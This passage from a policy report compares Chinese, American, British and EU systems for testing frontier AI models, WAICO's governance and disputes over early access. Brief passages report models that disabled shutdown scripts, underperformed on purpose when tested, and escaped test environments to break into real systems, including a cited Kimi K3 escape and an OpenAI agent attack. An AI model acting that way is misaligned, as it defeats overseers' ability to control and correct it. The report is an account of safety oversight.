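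The foreign ministry's and SESEC's summaries of the agreement don't cover how the Council votes or who pays for the Secretariat. Those two rules will largely determine how much say China has. If each of the 38 members had one vote and decisions took a simple majority, China would need 19 others on its side. If the Council worked by consensus, every member, including China, could block a proposal. If votes followed financial contributions, as they do at development banks, China would probably have the largest share by a wide margin, because its economy is several times the size of any other member's.

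SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. It will train people, share technology and organise joint research, so that developing countries can use AI and build some of it themselves. It will match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and encourage members to build open-source software together. It will also support the UN's work on AI and development.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from the communications body of Russia and other former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" and making AI systems interoperable among WAICO's tasks. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is not one of them. Technical standards cover a great deal of ordinary engineering, so WAICO's work on them need not rival Hassabis's plan. For example, a standard might set the format in which one hospital's AI system sends a scan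 to another hospital. That would let the two systems work together without showing whether either could help someone grow a virus.

The Council could still create a working group on dangerous capabilities. The group would need examiners, computing power and access to unreleased models. China is the only member with labs near the frontier, so it would have to supply most of the expertise and nearly all of the models. A test that WAICO wrote today would therefore apply mainly to Chinese labs, which Chinese regulators already oversee.

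### What it has done since July

So far WAICO has mostly gathered signatures. In early August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the text of its decision, and China became the first country to ratify it. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was still working to get the organisation fully running, and that it would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

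Russia has accepted the agreement by government decree. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree, so this may be when Russia accepted the agreement rather than when it takes effect for all parties.

Beijing has also tried to recruit America's allies and the United States itself to Waico. In October the European Commission told national experts that China had invited it to join, according to Rapporteur. The EU had by then signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. In November Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China would welcome the United States as a member, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Trump was due in Shenzhen for the APEC summit a few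 days later, so Beijing lost nothing by inviting the United States, and a refusal would look ungracious.

### Beijing's case against American leadership

No Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to Hassabis's proposal. Chinese statements about American leadership in AI mostly concern chips, trade and representation, with very little about who should write a hacking test. Beijing's view of a US-led testing standard therefore has to be inferred from its broader arguments, which apply more strongly to some of the American plans than to others.

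Chinese leaders' most frequent argument is about representation. In 2025 Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi told the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that AI development should not be a "solo performance" by one country but a "symphony of global collaboration". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at the same event, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to choose quotations that favoured the host. But Guterres's objection to control by a handful of companies does apply to a testing body that American labs would fund and whose first tests they would help write.

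Supporters of the American plans reasonably answer that writing a good test for biological weapons takes specialists, and that a leak becomes more likely as more governments see the questions. A Council of 38 states would also struggle to revise a test every quarter. These are strong reasons to leave the questions to a small expert group, but weaker reasons to let it set the pass mark, which depends on how much danger people are willing to accept in return for a more useful model. An engineered virus released in Ohio could kill people in Kenya, so Kenya's government has as much reason as any to want a say in the pass mark.

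The second part of China's case is development. Guo said in late October that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI on its own and to choose a path that suits its conditions, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*, a Serbian press report. A government whose hospitals have no AI is likely to care more about having a ministry that can run a decent model than about a safety review of the world's best one. Hassabis's essay offers such a country nothing comparable. The nearest American equivalents are Altman's promise of access for nations that follow the rules and Amodei's offer of chips to members of his coalition, but Washington and its partners would set the conditions for both.

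China's most concrete grievance is American chip controls. In his July speech, Xi warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, treats this as an obvious rebuttal of American policy. American officials justify the chip controls on security grounds, and in June the Commerce Department used the same kind of power to cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos. A Chinese official could use that cutoff as a strong example to persuade a country such as Malaysia that American approval could change overnight.

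China has also stretched its export controls, for example to cover algorithms like TikTok's. A government that depended on Chinese models would face a similar risk of losing access, though China has not yet switched off a model that foreigners were using.

Amodei's coalition of democracies is the most open to these objections, because the 2023 initiative explicitly opposed "exclusive groups" and drawing ideological lines. Altman's forum would meet the same objections if it admitted only democracies. Hassabis's compulsory stage is harder for Beijing to attack on principle, because China also decides which AI services may operate in its own market. The dispute would begin at the next step, when the American test became the model for other countries' tests.

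### What else China could gain

Analysts suspect that WAICO would also serve Chinese industry. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has financed ports, railways and power stations abroad, often built by Chinese contractors. China already has a large AI sector that could sell abroad. According to Xinhua, its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and it had more than 6,200 AI companies.

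Suppose the agriculture ministry of Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, wants software that recognises crop diseases from photographs. WAICO puts the ministry in touch with a supplier in Shenzhen, which adapts a free Chinese model, rents out the servers and trains the ministry's staff. The developer earns nothing from the model, but the servers and the support contract bring in money. When the ministry wants a second system, its staff already know the Chinese tools, and the ministry will probably judge the new product by the checks that came with the old one.

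Influence over standards could grow in the same way without anyone voting on them. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, and that Western governments are wrong to dismiss it as a show. SESEC is more cautious, noting that most members have limited technical capacity and leaving open whether the organisation will be truly plural or end in "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Both infer intentions from the design of an organisation that has yet to run a programme. The incentive is real, but a member could take Chinese training and still buy whichever model was cheapest.

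A new international body also earns its sponsor diplomatic credit. In May 2025 about 30 countries joined China in founding the International Organisation for Mediation, a forum in Hong Kong for settling disputes. Leung (2025) saw their support as a sign of Beijing's growing influence in developing countries at a time of tension over Trump's tariffs. Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba were among the founders, and all four signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai 14 months later. Some countries may therefore have signed it more because of their relations with Beijing than because of their views on AI.

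China's stated reasons may still be sincere. Chinese officials can believe that poor countries deserve better access to AI and also be pleased that Chinese companies would supply it, much as Hassabis can believe in safety testing while his employer benefits from predictable rules.

### The UN and the American refusal

China presents WAICO as a supplement to the United Nations. In September 2025, China and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia, India and several Central Asian states, backed the UN's core role in AI decisions, according to gmt8press (2025). A week earlier, the General Assembly had created two new bodies that China's action plan had supported.

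UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 (2025) set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report reviewing existing research on the benefits and risks of non-military AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

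The panel has no power to demand a model or run its own tests on one. Beijing therefore concedes little by supporting the panel, the Dialogue and WAICO together, since it can do so without giving foreign examiners access to any Chinese model. Its support still has some value, because an agreed account of the risks would help two rivals who wanted to negotiate a test.

The Trump administration has refused even that much. Kratsios, the White House science policy director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American policy was different in 2024, when the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a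 Chinese one on helping developing countries, both without a vote.

Beijing can use Washington's refusal to its advantage. Washington won't accept a UN panel whose reports bind nobody, yet Google's white paper describes an American body that sets "the global benchmark". The administration can consistently reply that it objects to central control, not to standards that each government adopts for itself. OpenAI's September plan would fit that position, and China could accept the principle as well. The two governments announced a bilateral dialogue on AI in September 2026, so the American objection to international bodies hasn't ruled out talks with Beijing.

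### Open to all, but led by whom?

Any state can join WAICO, as Beijing claims. But a member's influence depends on both the organisation's rules and its habits, and two older institutions show how much the two can differ.

China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing in 2016, and Britain, France, Germany and dozens of other countries joined. China has about 26% of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 75%. Both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese. The United States has a similar veto at the World Bank in Washington, where it has about 16% of the votes and changes to the founding articles need 85%. Every World Bank president so far has been an American citizen. Both banks have nonetheless served their other members well enough that few have left.

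A host country can lead an organization even when members have equal votes. Staff in the Secretariat write the first drafts, propose the budget and decide which expert to call, while a delegate from a small ministry may first see a proposal a week before the vote. The mediation body in Hong Kong chose the city's former justice secretary, Teresa Cheng, as its first head. If WAICO's Council also picks a Chinese official as head and fills the senior posts from Shanghai, a Brazilian seat on the Council will carry less influence than its equal vote suggests.

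Much the same doubt applies to the Standards Body. Any lab could approach it, but neither Hassabis nor Thomas gives foreigners a vote in running it. Beijing offers better representation, because WAICO's agreement gives Indonesia a seat on the body that makes the decisions, even if the host turns out to dominate it.

WAICO has much less to offer a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because it has not published test results for any model. CAISI has published results for Chinese models that an official in Jakarta can read today, though with the reservations an American source deserves.

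## How does China test its own models, and could the two systems fit together?

WAICO has no tests of its own, but China has required domestic testing since 2023. Before a Chinese lab can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to test the model and register it with the government. The required test covers what the model says, and much of it concerns politics. Chinese researchers also test models for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, but these tests are voluntary.

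### One filing, step by step

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet. Wong and Fedasiuk explain in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that the agency's Interim Measures of 2023 require models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China brought it into force on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

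Suppose a lab in Hangzhou wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, the lab samples the site, and it must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the lab samples the text again and then filters what remains.

Next the lab writes its test questions, which must cover 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, harming the national image or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy and badly wrong answers in fields such as medicine. The lab needs at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a bad answer, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about Chinese history and the political system, so a model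 can't pass by refusing every political question. The lab must update its questions at least once a month.

It then runs these checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions judged by people, 1,000 by software | 90% clean |
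| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The lab also has to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), set up a complaints channel, employ people to monitor the service, and act against users who keep entering forbidden requests. It sends its safety assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the file before the national office does. The lab can launch the service once it is on the registry. The lab must repeat its own assessment after an important update.

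The standard, officially numbered *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), is only recommended, according to its catalogue entry. But the Interim Measures are binding, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the standard as a supporting document for them. A lab that ignored the pass marks would need another way to satisfy the regulator. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese labs compete and how quickly they release models.

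The pass marks are also averages, so they would suit a weapons test poorly, because even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon would be too many. On paper, a model could fail completely on one subject and still pass both tests. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on promoting terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could get all of those wrong and still score 97.5%. In the refusal test, 12 of the 300 questions might be on the same subject, and the model is allowed 15 mistakes.

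The lab writes its own test questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. This risks the overfitting that Hassabis wants held-out tests to prevent, unless the regulator asks its own questions. Officials do seem to examine models independently of the labs' paperwork. Világgazdaság's *Kína lázadástól tart, és úgy megregulázza a mesterséges intelligenciát* (2025), a Hungarian report drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a kind of ideological exam that chatbots must pass before launch.

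The 31 risks do not include skill at hacking or designing a virus, so a model that can hack a bank could pass if its answers to the content questions were acceptable. The standard applies to services for the public, so a lab that only posts a model's weights online appears to fall outside it.

### Tests for hacking, biology and loss of control

Chinese guidance on severe risks has become more specific each year. In September 2024 an official framework included the possibility that future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

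The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The framework cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. It also describes models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores, which matches the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. It grades risks on five levels, according to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. The framework is guidance, so a lab that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

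China is closer to binding rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

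China has no single counterpart to CAISI. It takes part in international meetings of AI safety institutes through a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The network isn't a regulator, and no lab needs its approval to launch a model. Scientists from these institutions also work with Western scientists. Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, had a steering committee that included Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

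The most detailed Chinese results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The lab and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, set two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line is unacceptable. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. In July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, but no model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled research.

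Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used more complex hacking scenarios and retested five areas, but it did not retest biology or chemistry. The 2025 hacking result is badly out of date, because by September 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own.

Commercial labs in China have published much less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, listed twelve developers with a published policy on severe risks, none of them Chinese. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also showed no such policy for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. Zhipu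 had gone further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025.

Zhipu published a framework in November 2026, 21 months late. On this evidence, one Chinese institute regularly publishes results on severe risks and one large commercial lab has published a framework. American labs generally disclose more, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave a failing grade to Elon Musk's xAI, as well as to DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral.

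Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version of it that a well-equipped attacker could produce. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They recommend simulated tampering before release and audits with full access to the weights. Under the framework, green-zone models can go straight to open release, yellow-zone models need a staged or restricted release, and red-zone models must wait.

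Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely, and published the weights once it considered its evaluations complete. Zhipu made that decision itself, and the staged release didn't solve the problem that safeguards can be removed. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

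Their way of setting thresholds also creates a problem for any international standard. They count a risk as unacceptable when it exceeds what a society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without. But an open-weight release reaches both countries on the same day. A government with weak defences would have good reason to want a stricter threshold than Washington or Beijing chose.

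### China's limits on exporting models, and on using American ones

In July, Reuters reported from three anonymous sources that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to AI models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Two of the sources said the scope was still under discussion, and Reuters wrote that it was unclear when or even whether limits would take effect, as quoted in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

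On 16 October the ministry confirmed part of the story by publishing Announcement 48. One rule took effect that day: companies must register before they transfer any of 40 listed technologies abroad, 23 of them in AI. The rest is a draft, on which the ministry took comments until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

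- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, while four exceed the second, including Kimi K3. Open release could continue under the draft, which exempts weights that are already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. The ministry's stated reason for the curbs is that criminals or other hostile groups could use the models to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, which is similar to Washington's reason for restricting Mythos.

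If Moonshot gave CAISI the weights of an unreleased model, these rules would probably require registration now and a licence later. But the controls would not cover access through an app, a website or a programming interface, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The export rules would therefore still allow Chinese labs to let American examiners query a model on servers in China.

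Some labs have become more cautious before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg) that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen. They link these steps to the export proposal, but Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

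The measures against American models are less formal. Officials advised users to uninstall Anthropic's products, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the coding tool Claude Code from 10 July, after a developer found code in it that checked whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese lab. Anthropic said it had added the code to stop rivals copying its models and would remove it. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Neither the article nor Alibaba's policy is a legal ban, but American models are also missing from the registry required for services offered to the public.

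### Where the tests overlap

| | United States | China, compulsory filing | China, severe-risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Hacking under the June order; CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons | 31 content risks, including politics, discrimination and privacy | Hacking, biology, deception and loss of control |
| Tester | NSA and CAISI | The lab, with review by the cyberspace regulator | Research institutes and labs |
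| Legal force | Voluntary, though export controls took two models off the market | Compulsory for public services in China | Voluntary, with a compulsory standard for agents in preparation |
| Publication | Some CAISI results; the threshold for hacking is secret | Methods and pass marks | Frameworks and some results |

Hacking is the clearest overlap. Each government fears that the other's models will attack its networks, and each has restricted its own models partly for that reason. Chinese and American examiners could use much the same simulated attack.

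Hassabis's proposal and China's TC260 framework both cover loss of control. Hassabis wants examiners to look for deception and attempts to bypass guardrails, and TC260 lists the same behaviour. Both countries have recent examples. China's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a UK AISI test environment in August, a month after the OpenAI agents' attack. Both sides also worry about biological weapons, though China has published less on them. Hassabis wants watermarks too, and China has equivalent rules on labelling AI-generated images and video. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

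The two governments want opposite results on political content. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings of 4 June 1989 around Tiananmen Square, which helps them pass China's tests. CAISI has marked Chinese models down for repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, so an answer on Taiwan that helps a model pass in China could count against it in the United States. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips. Any American administration is unlikely to sign a standard that treats its own chip policy as a safety risk.

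Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese regulators have viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". That is a fair description of the compulsory test, but it fits the newer work on hacking and runaway agents much less well, since most of that work has nothing to do with ideology. Each government could keep running its political tests at home even if the two agreed on a hacking test.

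### How much could China copy?

MacCarthy suggests that China could adapt its existing review to severe risks, or "piggy-back" on the American system. The administrative part would be easy because the cyberspace regulator already has a registry, a filing procedure and the power to keep a service off the Chinese market, which is more than CAISI has. But the regulator would need new examiners, because people trained to spot forbidden statements about Tibet may not be able to tell whether a model has broken into a simulated power station. Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's security firms could supply some of them.

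China could copy the published parts of an American standard almost completely. It already uses similar categories of risk, and TC260 could issue the tasks and scoring methods as a Chinese standard. CAISI's published formula for combining test scores is free for anyone to use. Beijing might describe the borrowing as drawing on international practice. That was the Commerce Ministry's only explanation for the threshold of 10^26 operations in the October export draft, which matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI that California later adopted.

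China could not copy the NSA's classified threshold or Hassabis's held-out questions, so Chinese examiners would have to write their own versions and rewrite them whenever the Americans changed theirs. After a few revisions, the two tests might have little in common beyond their headings. American officials would then learn very little from a pass in Shanghai unless both sides had also run their tests on the same model and compared the scores.

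## Would allies and unaligned states rely on American tests?

Britain's government is probably the most likely to rely on American tests. Britain is a close ally, and its largest AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The two countries also test some models together already. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so each institute has seen how the other works. But in September the White House asked two American labs to keep their newest models from British examiners until American agencies had finished reviewing them.

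### What UK AISI contributes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Its yearly budget is about £66 million, according to the Greek outlet reporter.gr (*«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*). In October the British government promised another £120 million, AFP reported in The Straits Times (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the institute has over a hundred technical experts on its staff.

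Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, run their tests on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, because if two institutes give the same model different scores, they can rule out some differences in how their programs ran the test.

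The institute also builds tests that few others could. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to RFJ's Swiss report *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), the institute took five months to design, build and secure it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The simulated network had no human defenders, who might have stopped the models at a real company, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

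The examiners had expected the test to last for months. A government that relied on someone else's hacking tests would need a steady supply of new ones. If the American and British institutes each need five months to build a hard test, they could take turns and produce a new one every two and a half months. That gives Washington a practical reason to keep Britain involved.

### The dispute over early access

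Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations on 1 September 2026, but not to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, in the same letter, he said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

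On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources. One, a senior administration official, said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment.

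The White House only made a request, but the labs had seen in June what the government could do with a letter. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, describes their choice as withholding models from Britain or risking the White House's displeasure. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

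The American reason makes sense for Washington, because a model that finds new flaws in software gives its first users time to fix them before anyone else knows about them. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and examiners who get the model later have less time to warn them.

Testing in sequence also leaves the second tester too little time. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in 30 days and British examiners need 14 days with it. If both governments test at once, both can finish before the launch. If Britain has to wait while American agencies use the full 30 days that Trump's June framework allows, the lab must either delay the launch by two weeks or launch without the British test. Many labs would skip the British test, since it is voluntary.

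On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the report and said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan said in a speech that his government had worked with Washington and the labs "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (*Build machines that serve us*, The Tribune).

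His speech left some doubt about what had changed. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not one of the two labs in Politico's report. Ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In December, OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This is firmer evidence of access, but it covers only one OpenAI model and none of Anthropic's.

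Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Britain waited longer for Mythos 5.1, because it had been without that model since the start of September.

The institute could do little during those weeks, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Parliament could give it that power, but a British law would bind only the lab. If Washington forbade the lab to export the model, the lab would probably keep it out of Britain and wait. Lobbying by a cabinet minister seems to have worked. Narayan also credited a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles III with helping secure the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few other countries could count on that much attention. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant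 on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain is also trying to write part of the standard itself. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. The institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November and, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, promised drafts of voluntary industry standards within weeks. These would cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Burnham hopes to reach a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", so Burnham may find it easier to get American experts to agree on a test than to get Trump to sign a treaty.

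### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

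The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold Thomas suggests for an American body, so the European rules cover more models. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

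The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need EU approval before they release a model.

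A developer that passed the American tests could include the report as evidence in the file it sends to the Commission, and officials who found it convincing might not repeat the work. But the Act gives a foreign result no automatic legal effect, and the Commission would keep its power to run its own tests.

Coverage would be a problem too. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four severe risks:

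- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion that changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Hassabis's tests would address much of the first three risks, but he doesn't name manipulation. A developer that passed the American tests would still have to assess that risk for Europe.

Google's idea of automatic verification in "reciprocal jurisdictions" would probably require a new agreement or a change in European law. The AI Act lets the EU sign agreements under which certification bodies in other countries can do European checks. Those checks apply to certain high-risk AI systems, such as software in medical devices and some biometric systems, but not to general-purpose models.

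American tests could gain more weight if European standards bodies wrote them into a harmonised standard, a technical specification for meeting the Act's requirements. A developer that followed the standard would then be legally presumed to have complied. European examiners would need to see the tests first, so Hassabis's secret questions would have to be left out of the published standard or shared with Europe under a separate arrangement.

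The EU's powers also fall short in the kind of case that caused trouble for Britain, because they apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the Commission had little more basis than UK AISI for insisting on a test. Threatening to keep a model out of Europe gives the Commission no leverage if Washington has already kept it out.

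### The talks at Évian

European governments had seen this problem in June, when the Commerce Department's letter cut off every user's access to Fable and Mythos. The letter arrived on a Friday, and G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the following Monday. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026), published the day the letter arrived, already described growing tensions over AI.

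The Europeans hardly complained in public. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States should work together on AI and had "shared security interests". Leaders spent more than two hours with 11 technology executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. According to Arthur Mensch of Mistral, nobody addressed the suspension directly. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes the participants as more worried about Chinese competition than about the suspension.

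President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed it to defend critical infrastructure. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the compromise, a circle of "trusted partners" in which selected states and companies would get the strongest models if they accepted conditions of use and oversight that satisfied Washington. Macron also announced a platform for a group of democracies to define standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September.

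The formula did little for Europeans at first. The trusted partners that got Mythos back in late June were American companies and agencies, and in September the next version again went only to Americans. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that by August, CNBC's sources were saying the White House had taken over the labs' decisions about who gets frontier models, though the White House called participation voluntary.

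The summit's written results were also modest. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) found that digital matters made up 47% of the leaders' commitments in 2025 and a smaller share at Évian. The share fell largely because the leaders made so many commitments on other subjects.

Mensch, the bluntest critic of American standards, told Politico that "owning the standards and enforcing them" was the way for a company to become unassailable outside the United States. His company, Mistral, competes with the American labs, which gave him a commercial reason to say this. But a European regulator might well share his concern, given the American labs' part in funding the Standards Body and writing its first tests.

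### Can the country that certifies a model also switch it off?

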